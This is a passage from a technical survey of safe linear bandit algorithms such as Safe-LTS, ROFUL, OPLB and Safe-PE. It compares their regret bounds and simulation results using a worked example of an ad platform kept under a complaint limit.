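In the two-ad example with V_t = 100·I and β_t = 1, w is about 0.075 and α is about 0.73, so αx* is roughly (0.24, 0.49). This earns 0.49, less than the 0.598 from the platform's best known-safe action. The platform would not play αx*, but the proof only requires one known-safe action to compare with x*.

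Since the learner could have played αx*, the action it does play has an optimistic value of at least

α(θ̂_tᵀx* + κβ_t w) ≥ α(θᵀx* + (κ − 1)β_t w).

The inequality holds because θ̂_tᵀx* is at most β_t w below the true reward θᵀx*. For the learner to be optimistic, the right-hand side must be at least θᵀx*. Dividing by α turns this into

θᵀx* + (κ − 1)β_t w ≥ θᵀx* + (2/b)β_t w · θᵀx*.

Now β_t w cancels, which leaves κ ≥ 1 + 2θᵀx*/b. The learner does not know θᵀx*, but if ‖x‖ ≤ 1 and ‖θ‖ ≤ S_θ, the reward is at most S_θ. It can therefore use

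κ = 1 + 2S_θ/b.

With S_θ = 1.2 and b = 0.4, κ is 7. If the platform knew that its best safe reward was 2/3, it could use 4.33 instead.

The cancellation makes the exploration phase unnecessary. In Safe-LUCB, shrinking x* reduces the reward by an amount proportional to w, and the learner needs random actions to make w small. Here the extra bonus is also proportional to w, so it makes up for the loss even if the learner has hardly tested the direction of x*. Moradipari and colleagues point out that their version of the argument therefore doesn't require a proof that the smallest eigenvalue of V_t grows.

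The larger bonus also gets the platform that was stuck at (1/2, 0), earning 1/2, to explore. With no data on the second type, the platform can safely give that type a share of up to 0.4/β. With the ordinary bonus, the optimistic reward for this is β × 0.4/β = 0.4, which is less than 1/2, so the platform stays where it is. With κ = 7, the optimistic reward is 2.8, so the platform tries the second type immediately.

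### From optimism to a regret bound

Once the learner is optimistic in every round, the rest of the proof is the same as for an ordinary linear bandit. The optimistic value of x_t is at least θᵀx*, and the true reward of x_t is at least θ̂_tᵀx_t − β_t‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}. The regret of a round is therefore at most (1 + κ)β_t‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}. Adding up the uncertainties as before gives

R_T ≤ (1 + κ)β_T √(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))).

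This bound is again Õ(d√T). The factor 1 + κ is 8 in the ad example and would be 2 without a safety limit, so the larger κ alone makes the bound four times as large.

The bound is not very informative for short runs. With λ = 1, ρ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and S = 1.2, the bound for the ad example is about 104,000 over a million rounds, while a platform that stays at (1/2, 0) loses 167,000. Over 100 million rounds, the bound is about 1.3 million and the loss is about 16.7 million. Actual regret may be far below the bound in both cases.

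**A fixed κ can cause unnecessary exploration.** Suppose that V_t = 100·I, β_t = 1 and the platform's estimates are exactly right. With κ = 1, it plays its best known-safe action, (0.195, 0.805), for a reward of 0.598. With κ = 7, it plays (0, 1) because its uncertainty about that action is larger, and earns 0.5. If the estimates stay accurate, it needs about 30 more rounds of (0, 1) before the mixture looks better again. This exploration loses little reward and guards against getting stuck, but the platform did not need it here because it was not stuck.

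The platform must also choose κ in advance, using a bound on θ that may be loose. If it knows only that ‖θ‖ ≤ 10, κ rises to 51, and more data will not reduce it. Hutchinson and colleagues make this criticism and propose ROFUL, an algorithm that replaces the fixed κ with quantities the learner updates from its data.

Using separate radii for the two confidence sets can reduce κ. The formula above assumes that β_t measures the error in both θ and a. If the radius for a is only a fraction r of the radius for θ, the same proof gives κ = 1 + 2rS_θ/b. A platform whose radius for complaints is a tenth of its radius for clicks could use κ = 1.6.

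### Starting from a better action than doing nothing

The shrinking argument moves x* towards the empty action. If the learner knows another safe action x₀, the argument can move x* towards x₀ instead. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* uses this idea for a learner that draws each action from a probability distribution.

The algorithm is called OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit). In each round it

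1. estimates θ and the part of a that it does not already know from x₀;
2. keeps the distributions whose expected safety cost passes the safety test;
3. picks the one with the highest optimistic reward, using an enlarged bonus;
4. draws an action from it and observes the reward and safety cost.

The algorithm is given the exact cost c₀ = aᵀx₀, so it only has to estimate a in directions orthogonal to x₀. In the ad example with x₀ = (0, 1), this cost gives a₂ = 0.2, so the algorithm only has to estimate a₁.

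This works even if the platform must give all its slots to one type of ad in each round. If its upper estimate of a₁ is 1, the platform can show the first type with probability 1/4, because the expected cost is at most 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. As the estimate falls towards the true value of 0.8, the probability rises towards 1/3, which is the best safe choice.

To prove optimism, we put weight η on the best distribution and 1 − η on x₀. This mixture passes the safety test if

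η = (b − c₀)/(b − c₀ + 2β_t w),

where w is now the uncertainty at the mean action of the best distribution. This is the earlier α with b − c₀ in place of b. Let Δ_r be the difference in mean reward between the best distribution and x₀. Mixing loses (1 − η)Δ_r of reward, and the same algebra as before shows that a multiplier of 1 + 2Δ_r/(b − c₀) makes up for it.

The learner does not know Δ_r. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* assumes that mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, so Δ_r is at most 1, and sets the multiplier to 1 + 2/(b − c₀). Writing τ for the threshold b, it proves a regret bound of

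Õ(d√T/(τ − c₀)).

Because the learner draws its action at random, it collects data on that action rather than on the distribution's mean action. The differences between the two average out over time and add a term to the regret that does not change the √T rate.

The paper also has a simpler algorithm for K separate actions with no shared features. Its regret is Õ(√(KT)/(τ − c₀)), which is smaller by a factor of √K than the regret from treating the problem as a K-dimensional linear bandit. In simulations with four actions, averaged over 10 runs, the algorithm stayed within the cost threshold and approached the best safe reward. Its regret grew as the threshold τ came closer to the safe action's cost c₀.

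### The version for limits on every action

Pacchiano and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to learners that must stay within the limit on every action, not just in expectation. Their algorithm, LC-LUCB (linear constraint linear UCB), needs action sets that are star-convex around x₀ instead of the origin.

They also improve the multiplier. If x₀ earns r₀ and no action earns more than 1, Δ_r is at most 1 − r₀. The learner can therefore use 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(b − c₀), and regret is

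Õ((1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) d√T).

They prove a similar bound for OPLB. (For LC-LUCB, their theorem has the multiplier itself as a constant factor. It should probably be the multiplier plus one, as in the earlier paper, since the estimate of θ can also be off by β_t. The rate is the same.)

The table lists the values of the two formulas for three possible starting actions in the ad example. The last column uses the true Δ_r, which the platform does not know.

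| Starting action x₀ | Reward r₀ | Margin b − c₀ | Multiplier, 2020 | Multiplier, 2024 | Enough if Δ_r were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 6 | 6 | 4.33 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 11 | 6 | 2.67 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.65 | 0.02 | 101 | 36 | 2.67 |

The first row gives 6 instead of the earlier 7 because it bounds rewards by 1 rather than by the looser S_θ = 1.2.

The third starting action has only 0.017 less reward than x*, yet it has by far the largest multipliers, because its margin is tiny and the formulas allow for a possible gain of 1 or 0.35. A company whose current policy is already close to both the limit and the best safe reward would therefore explore much more than it needs to. If it can also leave slots empty, it would do better to use the empty action as x₀, with a multiplier of 6. Better formulas could reduce the unnecessary exploration, but Pacchiano and colleagues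 prove a lower bound that grows as the margin shrinks, so some loss is unavoidable.

The learner does not have to know r₀ and c₀ in advance. It can begin by repeating x₀ until it has estimated the margin and the possible gain to within a factor of about two. Up to constants, this adds

log(T/δ) · max((1 − r₀)/(b − c₀)², 1/(1 − r₀))

to the regret. For x₀ = (0, 1) the maximum is 12.5, but for (0.3, 0.7) it is 875, so a small margin is expensive here too.

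The same method works with several limits. The learner applies a safety test for each limit and calculates the multiplier from the smallest margin. If x₀ is far below the complaint limit but close to the opt-out limit, the opt-out limit determines how much the learner has to explore.

The optimistic value of an action is a convex function of x, which can be intractable to maximise even over a convex set. Pacchiano and colleagues show that LC-LUCB is fast when the action set is a finite collection of line segments that start at x₀. On each segment the best known-safe point is one of the two ends, so the learner only needs to compare a short list of candidates.

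### Safe-LTS: random noise instead of a bonus

Thompson sampling avoids this difficulty because the learner maximises a linear function. In each round, Safe-LTS, the algorithm of Moradipari and colleagues, draws a random vector ξ_t and changes its reward estimate to

θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) ξ_t.

The learner then plays the known-safe action with the highest θ̃_tᵀx. The factor V_t^(−1/2) makes the noise large in directions it has rarely tested and small in the others.

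The noise is added only to the reward estimate. The safety test uses the whole confidence set for a, so an unusual draw cannot make the learner play an action outside the known-safe set. Gangrade and Saligrama also perturb the constraint estimate, which requires extra precautions under hard enforcement.

A random learner can't be optimistic in every round, but it only needs to be optimistic often enough. To ensure this, the noise ξ_t must be anti-concentrated, meaning that it has at least a fixed chance of being large in any given direction. Without a safety constraint, this means there is a p > 0 such that, for every unit vector u, uᵀξ_t ≥ 1 with probability at least p.

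With a safety limit, the noise must also make up for the distance between x* and αx*. The learner could have played αx*, so it is optimistic whenever αθ̃_tᵀx* ≥ θᵀx*. Going through the same steps as for the bonus, we find that this holds if

uᵀξ_t ≥ 1 + 2S_θ/b, where u = V_t^(−1/2)x*/w.

The right-hand side is the κ of the optimistic method. So in the ad example, the noise in any given direction must exceed 7 with probability at least p.

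Normal noise with a standard deviation of 7 in each coordinate does so with probability 16%. Moradipari and colleagues suggest normal noise whose *variance* is 1 + 2S_θ/b. That also meets the condition, but with a variance of 7 the probability is only about 0.4%. Their regret bound contains a term proportional to 1/p, so the larger noise seems better for the theory.

The proof must also cover rounds without optimism, in which the sampled reward of x_t may be lower than the true reward of x*. Moradipari and colleagues adapt an argument from ordinary Thompson sampling to show that this shortfall is at most a multiple of the average uncertainty of the actions the learner would play after optimistic draws. If that uncertainty is large, the learner has at least a p/2 chance of making an optimistic draw and testing one of those actions. The total shortfall is therefore at most a constant divided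 by p, multiplied by the radius of the sampled parameters and by the sum of uncertainties over the run.

### Why the bound has an extra √d

The noise has to be large in every direction, because the learner does not know in advance which direction x* will make important. If each of d coordinates has a standard deviation of κ, the whole noise vector has a length of about κ√d. The sampled parameter can therefore be about √d times as far from the estimate as the optimistic method's parameter. This raises the regret bound from Õ(d√T) to

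Õ(d^(3/2)√T).

The extra factor of √d is only about 1.4 in the ad example, where d = 2, but about 7.5 for a recommender with 56 features. Moradipari and colleagues obtain the same order of regret as a known bound for linear Thompson sampling without a safety limit, so adding the limit increases the constants in their bound but not its growth with d or T. The extra √d appears in the regret bound they can prove, but this does not imply that Safe-LTS will perform worse than an optimistic method on a given problem.

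Random noise can also help a learner leave a poor action. In the earlier example, the platform is at (1/2, 0), with plenty of data on the first type of ad and none on the second. An ordinary optimistic learner would never switch to the second type, but a Thompson sampler switches whenever its random number for that type exceeds 1.25. With a standard deviation of 1, as in ordinary Thompson sampling, this happens in about 11% of rounds, so the platform would switch after about ten rounds on average. With the enlarged standard deviation of 7, it happens in about 43% of rounds.

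### What the simulations found

Moradipari and colleagues tested Safe-LTS over 10,000 rounds, mostly with actions in [−1, 1]⁴. They drew the entries of θ and a from a standard normal distribution and b uniformly between 0 and 1. The noise in the readings had ρ = 0.1.

The first experiment compared Safe-LTS with ordinary Thompson sampling that was given the feasible set from the start. Safe-LTS's average regret over 20 random problems was of the same order as this oracle's. The known-safe set therefore seems to have grown fast enough for the learner to find good actions.

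They also tried reducing the noise during the run. The noise level fell linearly from the required 1 + 2LS/b at the start to zero at the end, where L is the greatest length of an action and S bounds the lengths of θ and a. The idea is that the learner needs less noise to be optimistic as the known-safe set approaches the feasible set. This lowered regret in the simulation, but the proof of optimism does not cover this version because it requires the full noise level in every round.

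Comparisons with optimistic methods gave mixed results. Below, "naive" means optimism within the known-safe set with the ordinary bonus, and "inflated" means the same method with the larger confidence set for rewards.

| Test problems | Methods compared with Safe-LTS | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 30 random problems, d = 4 | naive, Safe-LUCB | Safe-LTS |
| One selected problem, d = 2 | naive, inflated | Safe-LTS |
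| Randomly generated problems | naive, inflated | inflated |
| 10 line segments from the origin, d = 10 | LC-LUCB | LC-LUCB |
| Random problems on the unit ball, d = 5 and d = 10 | LC-LUCB | LC-LUCB |

The first three rows come from Moradipari and colleagues and the last two from Pacchiano and colleagues.

The regret of the two optimistic methods varied a lot across the 30 random problems, while that of Safe-LTS was fairly stable. This suggests that the optimistic methods sometimes got stuck. Safe-LUCB was at a disadvantage because it is designed for a learner with no safety readings. Moradipari and colleagues also replaced its usual confidence sets with versions that were easier to compute.

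The selected problem has θ = (0.5766, −0.1899), a = (0.2138, −0.0020) and b = 0.0615. Safe-LTS did well on it, but the regret of the inflated method grew almost linearly with time. Moradipari and colleagues conclude that the inflated method does not have Õ(√T) regret in general. This conclusion appears to conflict with the bound Hutchinson and colleagues later proved for the same kind of bonus.

The likely explanation is that 10,000 rounds are too few for the bound to be informative. If the actions fill the square [−1, 1]², their length can reach √2, and the multiplier is then at least 29 because b is so small. The resulting regret bound is about 23,000, while the best safe action earns about 3,500 over the run. Regret could therefore look linear without contradicting the theorem. The simulation still shows that an inflated bonus can perform poorly in practice when the threshold is very low.

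However, Moradipari and colleagues report that the inflated method beat Safe-LTS in many cases on randomly generated problems. Pacchiano and colleagues found a similar result with LC-LUCB, which is also an optimistic method with an enlarged bonus. On their ten-dimensional problem, it had lower regret than Safe-LTS at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and it stayed within the limit. On the unit ball, they approximated the action set with a finite number of directions to make the optimisation tractable.

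These tests do not show that random sampling generally expands the known-safe set better than optimism does. Safe-LTS clearly improves on naive optimism, but much of the gain may come from exploring more, which a larger bonus also achieves. The evidence is also thin, because Pacchiano and colleagues averaged over only 10 runs and every response in both sets of experiments was exactly linear. For a platform with a few features and a short list of candidate actions, a larger bonus has the better guarantee and did well in most of the tests. Safe-LTS is more attractive when the action set is a large convex region, where maximising a linear function is much easier than maximising an optimistic value.

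## Choosing a direction first and a safe scale second

Hutchinson and colleagues avoid a fixed, inflated bonus by splitting each choice into two steps. Their algorithm, ROFUL, first picks a promising action that may be unsafe, then scales it down until it passes the safety test.

### Mix and volume

In the two-ad example, the platform chooses a mix (the fraction of shown ads that are of the first type) and a volume (the fraction of its slots that it fills). The mix is the direction of the vector x, and the volume determines its length.

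If the best safe action has a positive reward, it has the largest volume that the limit allows for its mix. If the platform could show 10% more of the same mix without breaking the limit, its reward would rise by 10%, so the smaller action could not have been the best. The table applies this rule to five mixes.

| First type's fraction of the ads shown | Largest safe action | What stops it growing | Mean reward |
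|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | slots | 0.5 |
| 1/5 | (0.2, 0.8) | slots | 0.6 |
| 1/3 | (1/3, 2/3) | slots and complaints | 0.667 |
| 1/2 | (0.4, 0.4) | complaints | 0.6 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | complaints | 0.5 |

The learner must therefore find the best direction and the greatest safe length in that direction. It is uncertain about both because it does not know θ, which determines how much a mix earns per slot, or a, which determines how many slots the mix may fill.

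In the dosing model of Dragazis and Pacchiano, the patient determines the direction, so the learner chooses only the length, which is the dose. The best dose is the largest feasible one if the drug's mean benefit for that patient is positive, and zero if it is negative.

### ROFUL line by line

The name stands for "restrained optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits". In each round t, the algorithm

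1. updates V_t and the estimates θ̂_t and â_t;
2. uses them to define the possibly-safe and known-safe sets;
3. finds x̃_t, the action in the possibly-safe set with the highest optimistic reward θ̂_tᵀx + β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹};
4. finds μ_t, the largest number between 0 and 1 for which μ_t x̃_t is in the known-safe set;
5. calculates min(b/(S_a‖x̃_t‖), 1), the scale that is safe whichever way a points, and takes the larger of this and μ_t as its scale γ_t;
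6. plays x_t = γ_t x̃_t and observes the reward and safety cost.

Line 3 uses the ordinary bonus. This is large enough because x* is in the possibly-safe set whenever the confidence set contains a. The learner could then have picked x*, so the optimistic reward of x̃_t is at least θᵀx*.

In the first round every action is possibly safe. With ρ = 0.1, λ = 1, δ = 0.05, S_a = 1 and S = 1.2, the platform picks one of the longest actions, say (1, 0). Line 5 allows a scale of 0.4, more than the 0.27 that the known-safe set allows, so the platform plays (0.4, 0).

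The next table shows later rounds, again with β_t = 1 and estimates that happen to be exact. The last column gives the reward when the bonus is inflated with κ = 7.

| Data | x̃_t | Scale γ_t | Action played | Reward | Reward with κ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V_t = 100·I | (0.452, 0.548) | 0.738 | (0.333, 0.405) | 0.536 | 0.500 |
| V_t = 10,000·I | (0.346, 0.654) | 0.964 | (0.333, 0.631) | 0.649 | 0.660 |

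With little data, scaling lowers the true cost from 0.471 to 0.348 and leaves about a quarter of the slots empty. ROFUL earns more reward than the inflated-bonus method in the first row and slightly less in the second. Neither row shows which method has lower regret over a whole run, since that also depends on what each method learns from its actions.

ROFUL also moves the platform away from (1/2, 0), where it was stuck. Since β_t is at least 1.2, the untested second type's optimistic reward exceeds the 1 that the first type earns, and the second type might cause no complaints. So x̃_t is (0, 1), and the platform plays (0, 0.4).

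Like the choice with an inflated bonus, line 3 can be hard to compute, and the possibly-safe set need not be convex even if the action set is. Gangrade and Saligrama call this step computationally infeasible in general, and their own method, S-COLTS, scales actions in a similar way but avoids the optimistic search. As with LC-LUCB, a short list of directions removes the difficulty. If u is the longest available action in some direction, the learner can stretch it to a scale of

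min(b/(â_tᵀu − β_t‖u‖_{V_t⁻¹}), 1)

before it leaves the possibly-safe set (or to full length if the denominator is not positive). It then compares one action per direction, plus the empty action.

### A scale that is always sufficient

Since x̃_t is in the possibly-safe set, its estimated cost â_tᵀx̃_t is at most b + β_t‖x̃_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}, so its upper estimate is at most b + 2β_t‖x̃_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}. The analysis of Safe-LUCB had the same bound for x*, and the same shrinking argument shows that αx̃_t passes the safety test if

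α = b/(b + 2β_t‖x̃_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}).

So γ_t is at least α. In the first row above, the formula gives 0.4/(0.4 + 0.142) = 0.738, which matches the scale ROFUL used because x̃_t lies on the edge of the possibly-safe set. ROFUL scales down the action it plays, whereas the earlier proofs scale down x* only as a step in the analysis.

For the regret bound, Hutchinson and colleagues need the uncertainty at x_t, the action that the learner plays and gets data on. Since x_t = γ_t x̃_t, the formula rearranges to

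1 − γ_t ≤ (2/b)β_t‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}.

They then split the regret of a round in two:

θᵀ(x* − x_t) = θᵀ(x* − x̃_t) + θᵀ(x̃_t − x_t).

The term θᵀ(x* − x̃_t) is the loss from a wrong optimistic choice. The usual optimism argument bounds it by 2β_t‖x̃_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}, which equals 2β_t‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}/γ_t. Line 5 keeps γ_t at or above b/S_a, so the loss is at most (2S_a/b)β_t‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}. Without this lower bound on γ_t, the learner could be very uncertain about x̃_t but play such a small fraction of it that the learner gained almost no information.

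The term θᵀ(x̃_t − x_t) is the price of scaling down. It equals (1 − γ_t)θᵀx̃_t, which is at most (2‖θ‖/b)β_t‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}. Adding both terms over all rounds, as in an ordinary linear bandit, gives

R_T ≤ (2(‖θ‖ + S_a)/b) β_T √(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))).

This is Õ(d√T), the same rate as for the inflated bonus. With the same probability of at least 1 − δ, every action stays within the limit.

### What the bound is worth in numbers

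In the ad example, ‖θ‖ is about 1.118, so the factor in front is 2 × 2.118/0.4 ≈ 10.6. The table compares the resulting bound with what the platform would lose under two simple policies that need no learning.

| Rounds T | ROFUL's bound | Bound per round | Loss from never showing an ad | Loss from showing only the second type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,600 | 1.06 | 6,667 | 1,667 |
| 1,000,000 | 137,000 | 0.137 | 666,667 | 166,667 |
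| 100,000,000 | 1,660,000 | 0.017 | 66.7 million | 16.7 million |

At 10,000 rounds, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the 6,667 lost by never showing an ad, which is the most any policy can lose in this example. The bound falls below the loss from never showing an ad after about 29,000 rounds (about three years if a round is an hour), and below the loss from showing only the second type after about 650,000 rounds (about 74 years).

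Actual regret may be much lower than the bound. With V_t = 10,000·I and β_t = 1, the proof bounds the loss in the round by 0.076, while the platform in the earlier table loses 0.018. The bound is loose partly because the proof uses the smallest possible scale, b/S_a = 0.4, when the actual scale is 0.964. The proof also bounds the reward of x̃_t by ‖θ‖, or 1.118, when that reward is about 0.67.

The bound still rules out the permanent trap that catches plain optimism, because a learner that lost a fixed amount every round would eventually exceed it. It also shows roughly how a change in the problem affects the guarantee. For example, the bound doubles if the company halves the complaint limit b. But it is a poor guide to how much revenue a platform will lose in its first year, or to which of two algorithms the platform should use. Simulating both algorithms with plausible values of θ and a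 would answer those questions better.

The safety guarantee holds from the first round, even while the regret bound is too large to be informative.

### ROFUL or a larger bonus?

The bound for the inflated bonus has the same form, with 2(b + S_θ)/b in place of 2(‖θ‖ + S_a)/b. ROFUL's bound is therefore smaller when

S_θ − ‖θ‖ > S_a − b.

The left side measures how far the assumed bound on θ exceeds θ's true length, and the right side how far S_a exceeds the threshold. ROFUL has the better bound if the designer knows little about the size of the rewards and the constraint is not very restrictive.

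In the ad example, with S_θ = 1.2, the left side is 0.08 and the right side is 0.6, so the inflated bonus has the better bound over a million rounds, about 104,000 against ROFUL's 137,000. If the platform knew only that ‖θ‖ ≤ 10, the left side would be 8.9 and ROFUL would have the better bound, about 813,000 against 4 million. Both bounds would exceed the loss from never showing an ad. A loose S_θ can also worsen ROFUL's bound, because β_t contains the larger of S_θ and S_a.

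Hutchinson and colleagues compared the two methods on random two-dimensional problems, with 30 trials per setting. In each trial, the learner could choose an action of any length up to 1 along one of ten random directions. The entries of θ and a were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The learner knew only that θ and a each had length at most √2.

| Threshold b | Rounds | Result |
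|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 1 | 50,000 | ROFUL had lower average regret |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | 100,000 | similar averages, but the inflated bonus varied less between trials |

They read this as support for the condition, since ROFUL did relatively better when b was large, but the support is only partial. Averaged over the random draws, the left side of the condition is about 0.65, while the right side is about 0.79 for the larger thresholds and 1.26 for the smaller ones. At these averages, the inflated bonus has the better bound in both settings, yet it lost one comparison and roughly tied the other. The condition may predict which way the comparison shifts, but it did not predict the winner.

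### When one direction is clearly best

Suppose the platform can choose only three mixes, at any volume: all first type, all second type, or one part first type to two parts second type. The best safe rewards of these mixes are 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3. Let Δ be the gap between the best direction and the next best, here 1/6. (Amani and colleagues' Δ was a safety margin. This one is a difference in reward, and it can be positive even if x* lies exactly on the limit.)

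A gap Δ limits how often ROFUL can choose a wrong direction. Extending the direction it plays in a round to the greatest length that is truly safe gives an action whose reward falls short of θᵀx* by zero if the direction is right and by at least Δ if it is wrong. Hutchinson and colleagues show that this shortfall is also at most (4S/b)β_t‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}, so ROFUL can choose a wrong direction only when its uncertainty ‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} is at least bΔ/(4Sβ_t).

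Each such round therefore uses up a minimum amount of squared uncertainty, and the squared uncertainties sum to at most 2d log(1 + T/(λd)) over the run. Dividing one by the other bounds the number of wrong directions by

B̄ = (32S²β_T²d/(b²Δ²)) log(1 + T/(λd)).

This grows like log²T. For the three mixes, B̄ is about 873,000 over a million rounds, which is not reassuring, but it rises to only about 1.3 million over 100 million rounds.

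The gap-dependent version, PD-ROFUL, runs ROFUL until it has played some direction more than B̄ times. That direction must be the best one, because ROFUL cannot play a wrong direction that often. PD-ROFUL then restarts and learns only how far it can go in that direction, which is a one-dimensional problem.

The first phase lasts at most 2B̄ + 1 rounds. Since β_T² grows in proportion to d, B̄ is of order d²/Δ², leaving out logarithms and b. ROFUL's regret over that many rounds is of order d√B̄, or d²/Δ. The one-dimensional phase adds Õ(√T), for a total of

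Õ(d²/Δ + √T).

When T is large, the √T term dominates, and it does not depend on d. Both terms grow as b shrinks, the first in proportion to 1/b² and the second in proportion to 1/b.

PD-ROFUL has to know Δ in advance, and its first phase can be longer than the whole run. In a run of one million rounds with three mixes, that phase may need 1.7 million rounds. Hutchinson and colleagues had this problem in their own simulation and made the first phase end in time by raising b from 0.5 to 0.9 and tightening the known bound on the vectors from 2 to 1.5.

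The original ad example has no gap, because a mix with slightly more of the first type than x* earns almost as much. A gap exists only when the best direction is separated from the others, as in a short list of mixes. Hutchinson and colleagues prove a similar result for the inflated bonus, so this kind of result is not unique to ROFUL.

### Safe-PE: eliminating directions

With a finite list of k directions, Safe-PE (safe phased elimination) can also reduce the dependence on d without a gap. It works in phases that start at one round and double in length. It keeps a list of directions that may still be best, each with the greatest length it has so far shown to be safe. During a phase, it repeatedly plays whichever of these actions has the most uncertain value. At the end of the phase, it estimates θ and a from that phase's data, drops the directions whose rewards look too low, and lengthens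 the others as far as the safety test allows.

The test for dropping a direction has to be lenient. Suppose the platform knows the second type's complaint rate precisely, but knows the complaint rate of the mix (1/3, 2/3) only as 0.4 ± 0.2. It can safely show that mix at two-thirds scale, for a reward of 0.44, while the second type alone gives a reward of 0.5 at full scale. If Safe-PE compared these rewards directly, it would drop the mix, which is the best direction, so it adds an allowance for how much a direction's safe scale may still grow.

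**Where the √d goes.** ROFUL's regret has one factor of √d from the sum of uncertainties and another from β_t, because its confidence set has to cover every direction and allow for actions that depend on earlier noise. Safe-PE fixes its actions for a whole phase without looking at the readings from that phase. If the noise is independent between rounds, as Hutchinson and colleagues assume here, the readings behave like those of an experiment planned in advance. The learner then needs an error bound for only k directions, and a bound for one direction covers all of its lengths, because the error shrinks in proportion to the action. With J phases, the radius is

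β = ρ√(2 log(4kJ/δ)) + √λ S.

Safe-PE's radius contains log k, where k is the number of directions, instead of the number of features d. With 56 features, 100 directions, a million rounds and ρ = 0.1, the part of the radius that allows for noise is about 0.5, compared with 3.1 for ROFUL. Safe-PE's regret is Õ(√(dT)) as long as k is much smaller than 2^d. If the directions are the corners of a d-dimensional cube, k equals 2^d, so log k is proportional to d and Safe-PE loses its advantage.

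However, Safe-PE's constants are far worse, and its bound grows with 1/b² instead of 1/b. With the ad example's b and S, the factor multiplying the radius is about 1,130, compared with 10.6 for ROFUL. With the same b and S, ρ = 0.1 and a million rounds, Safe-PE has the smaller bound only if d exceeds 100,000.

In a simulation, ROFUL clearly beat Safe-PE on a ten-dimensional problem where the directions were the coordinate axes and only the first axis had any reward or safety cost. This setup should have suited Safe-PE, which is designed for few directions. Hutchinson and colleagues note that optimistic algorithms often beat elimination algorithms in practice despite having weaker bounds. One likely reason is that Safe-PE keeps testing uncertain directions, even if they look unrewarding, until it can rule them out. There were only three trials, all with the same θ and a, so the result is weak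 evidence about other problems.

### Convex limits on several measurements

A platform may want to limit complaints and opt-outs together, allowing fewer opt-outs when complaints are high. Let c₁ and c₂ be the mean levels of complaints and opt-outs, and suppose the rule is c₁² + c₂² ≤ 0.16. This allows a level of 0.4 for one if the other is zero, or about 0.28 for each.

Hutchinson and colleagues call such rules linked convex constraints. The unknown matrix A has n rows, and the learner observes a noisy measurement of each of the n entries of Ax_t. The vector Ax_t must stay inside a known convex set 𝒢, which they assume contains a ball of radius r around zero. In the example, n = 2 and r = 0.4.

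The learner's uncertainty about Ax is now a box with a half-width of β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} in each measurement. An action is possibly safe if its box overlaps 𝒢, and known-safe if the whole box lies inside 𝒢. ROFUL otherwise works as before.

The proof again needs a scale that is always sufficient. Since x̃_t is possibly safe, its box contains some point u that lies in 𝒢. If we scale everything by α, then by convexity 𝒢 contains a ball of radius (1 − α)r around αu. Every point of the scaled box is within 2α√n β_t‖x̃_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} of αu. The box therefore fits inside the ball if

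α = r/(r + 2√n β_t‖x̃_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}).

This is the earlier formula with r/√n in place of b, and the regret bound changes in the same way. With two linked measurements, the main factor is therefore about 1.4 times as large. The √n appears because the proof fits a box into a ball. If 𝒢 is a list of separate limits, a box fits into it directly and the same argument works without the √n.

In 30 simulated problems with two measurements and a circular 𝒢, ROFUL's regret divided by √t levelled off over 100,000 rounds, as the theory predicts.

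### Scaling in related problems

*Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback* (2024) uses two similar steps when the objective changes every round. Its learner first updates one point by gradient descent on the possibly-safe set. It then moves the point it plays towards that updated point, while keeping the played point in the known-safe set. Zhang and colleagues scale proposed actions towards a known safe action in their quantum version of the problem.

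All these methods need the scaled action to be in the action set, and it may not be if the set has gaps. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) studies sets that are not star-convex, in problems with several steps. It recovers the scaling argument under an extra assumption about the set, but first needs a phase of pure exploration, which ROFUL avoids.

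## Losses that no algorithm can avoid

ROFUL and the methods with a larger bonus have regret of Õ(d√T), and their bounds grow as the limit b shrinks. To find out whether any algorithm could do better, researchers prove lower bounds, which show that for every algorithm there is some problem on which it loses at least a certain amount. The proofs usually compare problems that require different actions but produce data too similar to tell apart.

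### The cost of learning the rewards

If a = 0, every action is safe and the problem is an ordinary linear bandit. A guarantee that covers every possible a must cover this case, so the d√T lower bound of Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis also applies to safe linear bandits.

Zhang and colleagues give a version in which the source of the loss is easy to see. Apart from a fixed entry, an action consists of d − 1 numbers z_i between −1 and 1, and its mean reward is

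1/2 + (1/(16√T)) Σ v_i z_i,

where each v_i is an unknown sign, +1 or −1. The best action sets every z_i equal to v_i. Flipping one sign changes the mean reward of a round by at most 1/(8√T), which is too little to detect reliably in T noisy readings. On average, the learner therefore gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong, and each wrong sign costs order 1/√T per round. With d − 1 signs and T rounds, the total is of order (d − 1)√T, provided that T ≥ (d − 1)².

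This bound relies on a large action set and on rewards that become harder to tell apart as T grows, so it does not apply to a fixed θ. If the learner knows the feasible set and it has finitely many corners, an optimistic learner plays only corners. If every other corner is also worse than the best one by at least Δ, the learner's regret grows only like log²T/Δ.

### The cost of locating the limit

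*Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) shows that an unknown constraint makes losses grow as √T again, even when the corners are clearly separated. In the two-ad example, the platform can soon learn to fill all its slots and use up its complaint limit, but the mix that does this depends on a. If a₁ were 0.81 instead of 0.80, the best share for the first type of ad would be 0.328 instead of 0.333.

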